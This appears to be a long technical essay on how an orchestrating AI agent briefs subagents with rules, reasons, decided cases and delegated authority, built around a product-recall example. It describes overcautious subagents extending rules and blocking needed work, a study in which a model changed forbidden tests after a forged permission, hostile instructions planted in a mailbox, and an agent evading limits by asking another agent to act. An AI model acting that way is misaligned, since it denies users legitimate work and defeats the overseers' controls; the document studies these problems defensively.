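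Asking is worthwhile when *eH* is greater than *D*, where *e* is the chance that the subagent has misjudged the situation, *H* is the harm if it acts on that mistake, and *D* is the harm done by waiting for an answer. If one improper email does two hundred times as much harm as a short delay, the subagent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.5%. The officers in Shattuck and Woods's experiment were wrong far more often than that, even though they had more training and a longer explanation than the subagent has.

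*Claude's Constitution* similarly argues that clear rules make most sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Askell and Carlsmith explain even the constraints that they never want Claude to break, but they want Claude to keep to them even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. So a writer can give the reason for a rule without making obedience depend on whether the reader finds that reason persuasive in a particular case.

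Army doctrine is more permissive. Subordinates should contact their commander if there is time, but if they can't, they should depart from orders that no longer fit, as long as they stay within the commander's intent. Much of the difference comes from the stakes, since an officer who waits for permission may lose the battle, whereas a contact-list subagent that waits usually loses a few minutes. The doctrine also gives officers less freedom in some situations, depending on factors that include rules of engagement and legal or ethical ambiguity. Those situations resemble the kettle rule more than a change of route does.

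The policy fails when waiting is dangerous. Suppose the mailbox contains a message from a customer whose kettle is smoking. The rule as worded seems to forbid a reply, and the regulator hasn't heard about the fault. In the formula, *D* is now very large, and someone has to tell the customer to unplug the kettle at once. An orchestrator that knows the subagent can read the mailbox should anticipate this case and name a person who will deal with any report of danger immediately.

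Extending rules can also block necessary work. A subagent could decide that almost anything might reveal the fault, and refuse to ask the company's own warehouse for delivery records. If it then delegates part of its work, the next subagent may extend the rule further. Xu and colleagues found that when agents could only narrow each other's permissions, they blocked many of the actions that the job required. The subagent should therefore report each extension so that the orchestrator can lift it. The argument for extending rules is strong for messages that nobody can recall, and much weaker for work such as editing a draft, where a wrong guess is easy to fix.

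### Writing a one-sentence reason

The orchestrator should first look for the reason in what the user wrote, and quote it if it is short. If it has to infer the reason, it should label the inference as its own. If it has no idea, it can write "the user didn't give a reason".

The delegating agent should then name the harm the rule is meant to prevent and who would suffer it. Many of the reasons people write at work leave this out. "For compliance reasons" could describe almost any rule, "because legal wants it" identifies who made the demand but not what legal is worried about, and "to avoid a fine" gives only the penalty. A subagent could read all three and still not know whether to phone the retailer.

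The last part is whether the rule still applies when the harm seems absent. The user may want it to apply without exception, to apply until someone has checked, or to stop applying once the danger is clearly gone. Only the user can decide this, but the orchestrator often has enough of the conversation to propose a reasonable answer. If it doesn't, "ask me first" is the safest default for anything the subagent can't undo.

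For the first version of the kettle rule, the sentence after the user's own words might be:

> The regulator must hear about the fault before anyone else outside the company, so don't reveal it to anyone. If a message seems to reveal nothing, ask me before you send it.

If the issue is consent, and the user doesn't trust the company's records, it might be:

> Some people on the list may never have agreed to get messages from us, so don't write to anyone on it, even if the database shows that they consented.

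Before sending the brief, the orchestrator can try the sentence on a few cases the subagent is likely to meet. Under the first version, the subagent would not call the retailer and would ask before sending the test email. Under the second, it would not send the test email but could phone the retailer. It would also not reply to the toaster customer if that person is on the list, though the user would probably want it to. The orchestrator can fix that by adding "unless they wrote to us first and you are only answering their question".

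## Giving examples and instructions for interpretation

The reason for the kettle rule, given alone, led to the wrong answer about the toaster, and adding "unless they wrote to us first" corrected it. An orchestrator can try to prevent such misreadings by telling the subagent how to interpret the rule's wording, rewriting the rule before passing it on, or including a few decided cases. In experiments, each of these methods often makes models agree with one another more, but there is much less evidence that the reading they agree on is the one the rule-maker intended.

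### Measuring disagreement among readers

Judges interpret statutes using canons, which are conventional guides to reading legal text, and government agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tries both methods on language models.

They took 56 principles from an early constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and turned each into a rule about a response, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They then drew 5,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and asked five open-weight models whether each response complied. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 27 to 70 billion parameters.

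Their measure of disagreement was Shannon entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes, the disagreement on that exchange is

*D* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

The panel split on more than half of the exchanges for 20 of the 56 rules. It split most often over a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", where at least one judge dissented 94% of the time. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so a judge has to decide whether a response that doesn't mention it breaks the rule. The toaster question raises a similar problem, because the kettle rule's wording covers a case that its author probably never considered.

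### Telling a model how to read

For the five rules that split the panel most, He and colleagues added one of twelve instructions, ten of them adapted from specific canons. The "narrow" instruction was for the judge to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a purpose. The "broad" instruction was to ask what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted to achieve. Others were to treat any list as complete, or to assume that every word adds something. The table gives the average disagreement.

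| The response must… | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (treat lists as complete) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (every word adds something) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (treat lists as complete) |
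| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (Broad, among others) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (make the rule's parts compatible) |

Most of the instructions reduced disagreement, but a lot remained. Averaged over the five rules, Narrow and Broad each reduced it by about an eighth, and the best single instruction, that every word adds something, reduced it by almost a quarter. Some instructions also created disagreement on cases where the panel had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only the every-word instruction removed more disagreement from the split cases than it added to the others.

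Narrow and Broad worked about equally well, although they often call for opposite answers. An orchestrator therefore has to know which one the user would want, because it can't choose between them by seeing which one makes its subagents agree.

Leaving the instruction out also favors one reading. Where the two readings conflicted, all five models leaned towards the broad one by default, although most leaned the other way on a few rules. This seems to contradict the experiments with rules such as the ban on shoes, where wording counted about twice as much as purpose. The kind of rule may explain the difference. "No shoes" has a clear literal meaning, while "minimize overall threats to humanity" hardly has one, and the kettle rule is closer to the ban on shoes.

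A kettle subagent told to go by plain meaning would probably hold back the test email, phone the retailer and leave the toaster customer waiting. Telling it to go by purpose helps little unless the brief also states the purpose, since the subagent would otherwise have to make one up. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the same dilemma for AI systems that obey the law. An agent that follows the letter of the law may look for the nearest action that technically satisfies the wording, while one that follows its spirit must first decide what the law is meant to achieve.

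Models also differ in how they interpret an instruction to read a rule cautiously. The rule that required a cautious reading was one of the five that split the panel most. Berlin and Swanda (2026) had the same problem with the content moderation definitions in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Their definitions stated how conservative a judge should be, for example "HIGH" or "MODERATE", but models given the same level still decided edge cases differently.

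Describing the behaviour is probably better: "If any reasonable reading forbids an action, don't take it, and return the item to me." A kettle subagent with this instruction would take none of the three actions, and the orchestrator would have to answer the toaster customer itself.

### Rewriting the rule

In the other half of their study, He and colleagues changed the rules instead of the readers. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each exchange under all twelve instructions, and the spread of its answers stood in for disagreement among readers. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules with the widest spread, in a loop:

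1. The smaller model sees a rule and three exchanges on which the twelve readings split sharply.
2. It writes ten revisions.
3. The judge applies each revision to a separate set of difficult exchanges, and the revision with the least disagreement replaces the rule.
4. The loop repeats for up to ten rounds and stops early when the improvement falls below 0.01.

The researchers also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, basing 80% of the reward on agreement and 20% on closeness to the original wording. Seven people compared the revisions, and the table gives shortened versions of the best ones that a majority said kept the original meaning. The scores come from the 5,000 exchanges, which the researchers had not used in the rewriting.

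| Original: the response must… | Revised: the response must… | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and related rights | Not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
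| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are much larger than those from the reading instructions, but they show only that one model gives the same answer under twelve instructions, not that different models agree.

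The loop without training often changed what a rule meant. Most of the seven people accepted only one of its five final revisions. The loop turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The loop presumably selected this version because any judge can tell whether a response contains a song.

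Even accepted revisions are worth checking against what the rule's author intended. An answer about spreadsheets doesn't oppose torture, so it may break the original rule, but it clearly satisfies the revised one. Once the revision dropped the duty to speak up, most conversations became easy to judge. The rule's author may well have wanted that change, but the agreement score doesn't measure that. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the author's intent.

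An orchestrator could clarify the kettle rule by rewriting it as "Don't reveal the fault to anyone outside the company until legal has signed off", or as "Don't write first to anyone on the contact list until legal has signed off". Subagents would probably apply either version consistently, but the two require opposite decisions on both the test email and the call to the retailer. A loop that only reduced disagreement could produce either version, or "Send no messages".

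Berlin and Swanda avoid this by leaving the choice to a person. They have models from different developers apply a definition, trace each disagreement to the passage that caused it, and have an AI system draft a correction, which a human accepts, changes or rejects. Their definition of harassment grew to more than 300 lines. Compared with a one-paragraph definition, it cut disagreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini about harassing intent from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, their largest improvement.

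Most of those conversations were ordinary, and harassment is rare in ordinary conversations. This helps explain why there was so much less agreement among the judges who applied OpenAI's equally detailed Model Spec to deliberately hard requests. A very small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, benefited less because it tended to match harmful keywords and ignore the exceptions. Still, the corrections improved accuracy as well as agreement. The harassment definition's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

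Writing 300 lines makes sense for a company that delegates the same task thousands of times, but not for one contact-list subagent. Models also seem to handle the length better than people do. When Berlin and Swanda gave three models and three people the same long definition of non-violent crime, the models disagreed among themselves on 84 conversations per 1,000, and the people on 301.

Later work has extended the study by He and colleagues more than it has tested it. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study but uses existing law unchanged. It had models criticise and revise their own answers in light of articles from the French penal code. This cut the share of harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash from 62.3% to 3.6%, compared with 14.5% for Anthropic's original method, which uses general principles. The experiment didn't check whether different models read the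 articles in the same way. Nobody seems to have tried the twelve instructions again with current models.

### Examples against written rules

Content moderation allows a fairly direct comparison of rules and examples, because a platform has both a policy and a record of past decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models either the social network Bluesky's policy or ten moderated posts for each kind of violation plus ten safe posts. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only 27 of the posts broke the rules, so the two scores are effectively tied. Most open-weight models did worse with examples than with the policy.

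Detailed rules about what counts as a violation improved every model, while the principles behind the policy helped mainly the Qwen models. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) also supports written rules. With two small models, policies drafted by an AI system outperformed examples written by people in all five categories of harmful content. The advantage was largest in subjective categories such as harassment.

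Which examples a model gets can matter more than whether it gets any. Majumdar and colleagues compared typical examples of each violation, random ones, and the ones most similar to the post under review. Typical examples generally worked best. The most similar ones did much worse because they led models to flag too many posts, often as rude. These similar examples all came from posts that Bluesky had moderated, while the safe examples came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. A borderline post therefore appeared alongside the most similar forbidden posts but no similar permitted ones, which may explain the excess flags.

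*EdgeLM* (2026) also found a weakness in using the nearest examples, which tend to share the likely answer and so reinforce it. Instead, it picks examples near the boundary between two answers, which beat the other selection methods on fifteen datasets and five models. *MarginSel* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for the same choice, in which cases far from the boundary contribute little to the model's answer. Both papers concern classification, and *EdgeLM* uses tabular data, so neither shows that boundary cases beat typical ones for applying a policy.

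*Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit advertising, found that gains levelled off at around 16 to 32 examples when there were two possible answers, and that tasks with many categories needed more. An orchestrator rarely has 16 cases that have already been decided under a rule the user has only just written. None of these experiments isolates how the order of examples affects the way a model applies a policy.

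### How similar cases mislead

The most careful test of precedents is by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They wrote 65 requests that were close calls under public refund, warranty and insurance policies. In one, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The models saw the written policy, the request and three past cases nearly identical to it. The researchers then changed either the facts of the past cases or their recorded decisions.

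DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the hot-water refund in three of six tries when given no past cases. It never approved the refund when shown three weak claims marked as denied, and always did when the same three were marked as approved. Over all 65 requests, switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised its approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models tested also followed the recorded decisions. The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no such tendency.

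The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases didn't include decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing strong claims than after seeing weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with having no running water at all.

The two effects can partly cancel, with odd results. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests. Adding three correctly decided denials lowered this to 32.1%, but adding three correctly decided approvals also lowered it, to 40.0%. Correct precedents can also make a strong model worse. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the consensus of three human annotators 94.9% of the time. Adding correctly decided cases from a database reduced its agreement by 15.4 points.

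A warning only partly reduces the effect of past decisions. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on them reduced their effect from 39.0 to 29.1 points, and telling it that the records might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8.

The written policies in this experiment already contained the criteria, so the cases added little. The kettle user's sentence doesn't specify whether test emails are allowed, but a decided case might, so precedents should help a kettle subagent more than they helped these models. But the orchestrator should avoid giving only flagrant violations as examples. If the one forbidden example is a mass email about the fault, a test email will look harmless by comparison, even to a subagent working for a company worried about consent.

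A subagent may also treat the examples as a complete list. If the brief forbids phoning retailers and emailing owners, the subagent may conclude that it can write to a repair shop. This inference is understandable, since lawyers have a canon that expressing one thing implies excluding others. The orchestrator can prevent this misreading by adding "these are examples, not a full list". It should also say what a past approval covered and whether it still applies, because agents can mistake an old exception for permission.

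Even correct examples can lead models to agree on wrong answers. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, to sort legal requirements into those that code can check and those that need judgment. More detailed instructions with eight worked examples made the models unanimous on 71 requirements that had divided them, but they were right on only 57.7% of those. With eight different but equally correct examples, they were right on 75.9% of the requirements they newly agreed on. The models were sorting rules, not applying them, but the results show how much accuracy can depend on which examples a writer chooses.

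Examples also help less with cases that differ from them. When Yao and colleagues replaced the near-identical cases with cases similar to a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 39.6 points to 6.3. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, found a similar limit in training. Boundary cases improved a company assistant's decisions on the two boundaries they covered by 17.5 and 20.0 points, but had no clear effect on a third. In the kettle recall, a case about emailing customers may therefore give little help with a call to a retailer.

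### Two decided cases for the kettle recall

Suppose the user has told the orchestrator that answering the toaster customer is fine and phoning the retailer is not. Both decisions are correct if the regulator has to be told about the fault first. The orchestrator includes them in the brief but doesn't explain the reason, so the subagent has to work out what they imply for the test email. The two cases differ in at least four ways, and the subagent could draw a different lesson from each difference.

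| What the subagent thinks made the difference | What follows for the test email |
|---|---|
| One was written and the other was a phone call | Send it |
| One answered a message and the other started a conversation | Don't send it |
| One went to a customer and the other to a shop | Send it |
| One had nothing to do with the fault and the other would reveal it | Send it |

Three of the four lessons lead to the right answer, but two of those do so by accident. A subagent that thinks phone calls are the problem would also be willing to email the retailer about the faulty batches.

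A better pair keeps everything the same except the fact that matters:

> Subordinate agents may not phone a retailer to ask how many kettles from the faulty batches it sold, but they may phone the same retailer to ask about its usual kettle order.

Now the channel, the recipient and who starts the conversation can't explain the difference. The only remaining difference is that one call reveals the fault, which implies that the rule is about revealing the fault and that the test email is acceptable. If the user is instead worried about consent, the orchestrator needs another pair, such as writing to a customer to ask whether a toaster arrived (not allowed) and answering the same customer's question about it (allowed). That pair suggests that the test email isn't allowed, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may contact the retailer.

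*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the same technique for aligning models with human decisions. People judge cases that differ only in, say, a person's age, and if their decision changes when the person is an adult instead of a minor, a model can learn that age matters in such cases. *Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of training, argues that examples of varying similarity teach a model to use the relevant ones instead of copying blindly. Neither paper tested a pair like this in a brief, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend its cases to a new one.

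The pair of kettle examples could still mislead a subagent. It might decide that the word "faulty" made the difference and ask the retailer about kettles with certain serial numbers, which would reveal almost as much. Adding "because the first call would tell them about the fault" prevents this misreading.

Both decisions must come from the user. If the user decided only the first case, the orchestrator can ask one short question about its twin, which reveals more than asking about an unrelated case. If the orchestrator makes up the second decision instead, it should label that decision as a guess, since subagents may follow an invented precedent as readily as a real one.

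### Comparing the four methods

No experiment seems to have compared the effects of a reason, decided cases, a reading instruction and a rewritten rule on the same borderline cases and checked the results against the rule-maker's answers. The moderation study by Majumdar and colleagues comes closest, but its examples and rules covered a whole policy, and it had no reading instructions. The ratings below are therefore judgments based on separate studies and the kettle example.

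| Method | Length | New cases | Ease of checking | Risk that the orchestrator invents content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the rule | A sentence or two | Good, if it names the harm | The user can confirm it quickly | High, if the user never gave one |
| Decided cases | A line for each | Weak, except for close matches | Easy to compare with what the user decided | Low for real decisions, high for made-up ones |
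| Reading instruction | One sentence | Covers everything, but models still differ | Hard, because it settles no particular case | Moderate: it chooses an approach for the user |
| Rewritten rule | About as long as the rule | Good for cases the writer foresaw | Easy to apply, but someone must compare it with the original | Highest, if it replaces the user's words |

A single brief should usually start with the reason for the rule, because one sentence of explanation settles both the test email and the phone call. Decided cases are more useful when the user has made decisions without explaining them, or when a reason such as "protect the regulator's position" could justify almost anything. A reading instruction works best as a fallback for questions that the reason and the cases don't settle.

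An orchestrator that rewrites a user's rule should quote the user's sentence beside its version and mark that version as its own reading. A subagent that finds evidence of a consent problem can then see that the orchestrator may have misunderstood the user.

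## Passing on authority, and when a subagent should ask

When a brief contains both the user's sentence and the orchestrator's reading of it, the subagent needs to know which to follow if they conflict. It also needs to know who can end the rule. The user made the kettle rule, the legal team can meet its condition, and the orchestrator only passes it on. A subagent that can't tell these roles apart may accept permission from any of the three.

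### Who made a rule and who can lift it

Meeting a rule's condition is different from lifting the rule. Once legal signs off, the kettle rule no longer forbids anything. But if a lawyer tells the subagent, "Don't wait for us, just email them," legal still hasn't signed off, and only the user can lift the rule.

The user can't lift every rule either. Suppose the company's system prompt forbids exporting payment details, and the orchestrator has asked for results in batches of a hundred.

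| Rule | Who made it | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Never export payment details | The company | A decision by the company |
| Don't contact customers until legal has signed off | The user | Legal's sign-off, or a decision by the user |
| Send me the results in batches of a hundred | The orchestrator | A decision by the orchestrator |

If batches of a hundred are awkward, the subagent can ask the orchestrator for another number and take the answer as final. But the orchestrator's answer about the user's rule is only as reliable as its knowledge of what the user said. The brief can show who set each rule by putting "company", "user" or "mine" after it.

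### What standing the orchestrator's message has

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. From highest to lowest authority, the order is OpenAI's fixed rules, OpenAI's system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context can override. The assistant's own messages, tool results and text quoted in any message have no authority, so a model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the one OpenAI published in October 2026 and found the order essentially unchanged.

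A brief is hard to place in this order because a model wrote it, but the software decides how to label it. A brief delivered as a user's message has a user's authority, while one delivered as a tool's result has none. As described earlier, one version of OpenAI's software kit collapsed the conversation, including the user's words, into a message labelled as the assistant's. A model that applied the order strictly would then give the user's own rule no authority.

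The same problem affects two practices recommended earlier, quoting the user and keeping rules in a shared file. Neither quoted text nor a file that the subagent opens with a tool has authority on its own. A sensible model would probably follow the rules anyway, but the orchestrator can remove the doubt by saying that they must be followed. It can write "You must follow this rule from the user" before a quotation, or "follow the rules in this file" when it refers to a file. "See this file for background" may not give the file authority.

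In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say that when one Claude model directs others, it acts as their operator or user, so they should normally do as it asks. The orchestrator should treat whatever they send back as information, not instructions. Delegation can't expand the authority to approve something, so if an agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave approval, and check it against other information if the consequences could be serious.

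OpenAI similarly asks for an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Only the original user or developer can widen this scope, even if a wider one would serve the user better. Every subagent works under the same scope and must respect later changes, including an order to stop.

The orchestrator can give the kettle subagent work, stop it, and add restrictions, but it can't lift the user's rule. It can only report that the user has lifted it or that legal has signed off. The subagent can usually accept a new restriction without proof, because a mistaken restriction leaves some work undone, while a mistaken permission may lead it to send an email that can't be taken back.

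### How "legal is fine with it" becomes a false permission

A company lawyer reads the draft recall notice and writes to the user, "The wording is fine." The user tells the orchestrator, "Legal is fine with the notice." The orchestrator then writes to the list-checking subagent, "Legal is fine with it, so go ahead and confirm the addresses." The subagent has a rule against contacting customers until legal signs off, but it sends the test emails because the message seems to report that sign-off.

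The lawyer approved only the text, not sending it to anyone, and may not have started checking who had consented to messages. Nobody in this chain lied, but each person or agent left out a limit that seemed obvious at the time. "The wording" became "the notice" and then "it", which made the approval sound broader than it was.

A false permission can also come from outside the chain. The list checker can read the company mailbox, where anyone could write, "This is legal, you're clear to go." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses an inbox as its example of a tool that an agent may legitimately read but that can contain hostile instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports a two-week laboratory study in which agents with email accounts complied with people who weren't their owners.

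*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested forged permissions on three models. Each of seven programming tasks contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass, and the agents were not allowed to change the tests. In one condition, the first message included a claim that a human had cleared the agent to change the tests for this task only, but the system prompt, which had higher authority, still forbade it.

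Under a strictly worded system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated the matter to a human in all 13 runs and never changed a test. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in seven of nine. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the test in two of seven runs when it had a command line and a text editor, but in none of seven when it could edit files only by writing a formal patch. There were few runs, and the two sets of tools differed in more than ease of use. Still, Sol seriously considered the forbidden change in five of the seven runs with the command line and editor, and in one of the seven limited to patches. A false permission may therefore do more damage when the subagent already has the means to act on it.

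In that experiment, the agents had a clear prohibition from a higher authority to compare with the forged message. The kettle subagent may have only the brief, which contains both the rule and the supposed permission. To judge the permission, it needs a record of the approval:

| Part of the record | Entry for the lawyer's approval |
|---|---|
| Who gave it | The company lawyer, by name |
| For which action | The wording of draft 3 of the recall notice. It doesn't cover sending the notice or any other message |
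| Until when | Until someone changes the wording |
| Where to check it | The 11:05 entry in the approvals log, which agents can read but can't edit |

With this record in the brief, the subagent can see that the approval has nothing to do with test emails. The last entry matters most because it lets the subagent check the approval without relying on the orchestrator's summary. OpenAI also recommends recording an agent's scope in a structured form, with fields such as allowed tools, maximum cost and latest time. It requires a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Its example record doesn't include who gave an approval or where to find it, so a developer who uses that format for approvals should add fields for both.

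### Permissions that can only narrow

A record helps a subagent that reads it carefully, but Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, prefers a design that doesn't depend on the model at all. Software outside the model holds the permissions and checks each action before it happens. High-impact actions need an approval token, which the software verifies. No sentence in a brief can count as authorisation, so an orchestrator couldn't get an email released by writing "legal is fine with it".

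The software describes an agent's permissions as a scope with four parts, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the combinations of actions it may not take in one session. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's scope with the scope written for the second agent's role:

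*S*<sub>new</sub> = (*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>)

The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, but it inherits every forbidden combination from either. No step can add a permission or remove a prohibition, so the scope at the end of a chain can't be wider than at any earlier point.

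Suppose the orchestrator may read the customer database, browse the web, send email, make calls and publish pages, but the role of list checker includes only reading the database and browsing the web, so the list checker gets only those two actions. If it starts a helper whose role normally includes email, the helper still can't send any, because email is outside the list checker's scope. The orchestrator's scope can also forbid combining customer data with outside websites. Otherwise, a subagent allowed both to read addresses and to browse the web could paste the addresses into an online checking service, breaking the user's rule about keeping customer data on the company's servers.

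To test the software separately from the model's judgment, Muruaga inserted an attacker's action into each run, as if the attack had already deceived the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the software, depending on the type of task, and in none with it. The software also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, it lowered agents' success rate on their real tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

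These figures cover attacks, not honest misreadings. Muruaga also does not settle whether an action within an agent's permissions is the right one. If the list checker needs email for something else, the software may let it send the test email too.

The loss of useful work was much larger when Xu and colleagues had agents narrow each other's permissions, and completion fell by up to 36 points. The tests were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the way Muruaga's software sets permissions may explain some of the gap. It calculates each scope from a role that someone wrote in advance, so an overcautious orchestrator can't keep tightening it. A badly written role, however, will be wrong in every run.

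Developers shouldn't assume that their software limits what a subagent can do by default. Under OpenAI's multi-agent API, subagents share the tools available to the whole request. In ZeroClaw, an agent framework, a subagent that runs as the same agent as its parent gets all of the parent's permissions except those the parent takes away.

### Getting another agent to do it

Narrowing does not fully restrict an agent that can ask an unrestricted one for help. Suppose the list checker has no email account, but the company runs a separate mail agent for all departments. The list checker asks it, "Please send a short test message to these forty addresses and tell me which ones bounce." The mail agent is allowed to send email and has never seen the kettle rule, so it sends the messages.

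Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its authority for someone who doesn't have it. The list checker may simply treat the mail agent as another tool for checking addresses, without intending to evade anything.

Knowing who sent the request isn't enough to prevent this. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which establishes whether they may have the action done. The mail agent can be certain the request came from the list checker and still not know whether the user allows it. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each action traced back through the tool, subagent, orchestrator and operator to the person whose authority it uses.

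*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes intersecting the agents' authority, so that an action is allowed only if every agent involved has the authority to take it. In the kettle recall, the mail agent's software would check whether the list checker was allowed to send the message itself, and refuse if not. This works only if the request includes a reliable record of its origin, which a company's older mail agent may not receive.

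Until the software does this, the brief can include a line such as "Don't ask another agent or service to do anything you aren't allowed to do yourself." According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October 2026 Spec includes a similar instruction not to get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which isn't evidence that they already do.

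### What software can check

Software works best on the parts of a rule that can be stated as exact tests. Besanson divides such tests by when they have to run. Hard constraints block an action before or while it happens, soft ones allow some excess and correct it afterwards, and escalation constraints send the decision to a person while there is still time to act on the answer. In a simulated purchasing task, the system committed no hard violations when its tests were exact, which is almost true by construction, but violations rose as the tests became less accurate. A test that doesn't cover a kind of harmful action will let it through every time, and no violation will appear in the logs.

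For the kettle rules, the division looks like this:

| Rule | Software can check | Someone still has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Don't contact customers until legal has signed off | Whether the log contains an approval for this action, and whether the recipient is in the customer database | Whether a test email is "contact", whether a retailer is a "customer" and what the sign-off has to cover |
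| Keep customer data on our own servers | Where a request goes, and whether it contains an address from the database | Whether the number of buyers in each town is still customer data |
| Don't say what caused the fault until the lab has reported | Whether the lab's report is on file | Whether "we have changed our supplier" gives away the cause |
| Use British spelling in anything we publish | Most of the spelling | Whether a draft on a public test page counts as published |

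Blocking all email is the easiest way to enforce the first rule, but it also imposes one interpretation of that rule, under which the toaster customer gets no reply. The person who writes the check should have the same background a subagent would need, including the reason for the rule. The software then applies that person's interpretation every time, even if it is wrong.

### What to do when the brief leaves a case open

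Some cases will be covered by neither the brief nor the software. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. A subagent that reaches such a case can ask, take the cautious reading and continue with the rest of the task, stop and report, or proceed and flag what it did.

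The choice depends on how bad a mistake would be, what waiting costs, and whether anyone can answer. Let *e* be the chance that the user would forbid the action, *H* the harm it would then do, and *B* the benefit lost if the subagent holds back from something the user would have allowed. *D* is the cost of waiting for an answer, and *a* is the chance that one comes in time. If the subagent holds back whenever nobody answers, the average costs are:

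- Going ahead: *eH*
- Taking the cautious reading: (1 − *e*)*B*
- Asking: *D* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)*B*

Asking is better than the cautious reading when *D* is less than *a*(1 − *e*)*B*. The numbers below are invented and scaled so that *D* equals 1.

| Case | *e* | *H* | *B* | *a* | Go ahead | Cautious reading | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test email, with the user at work | 0.3 | 200 | 10 | 0.9 | 60 | 7 | **1.7** |
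| Test email, in the middle of the night | 0.3 | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 60 | **7** | 7.7 |
| Reply about the toaster | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 0.9 | **0.5** | 9 | 1.9 |

Overnight, nobody is there to answer a question about the test email, and that alone makes asking slightly worse than returning the address as unconfirmed. A subagent can't calculate these numbers precisely, but the orchestrator often knows enough to tell it which of the four choices to use.

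| Choice | When it fits | Kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A mistake would be hard to undo, and someone can answer soon | Test email during the day |
| Take the cautious reading and carry on | A mistake would be hard to undo, nobody can answer soon, and the rest of the work can continue | Test email at night: return the address as unconfirmed |
| Stop and report | Every way of finishing seems to break a rule, or two rules conflict | Only an outside website can open the old contact file, but customer data must stay on the company's servers |
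| Proceed and flag | A mistake would be easy to undo or do little harm, and waiting would cost more | Merge two entries that look like the same customer, and keep the originals |

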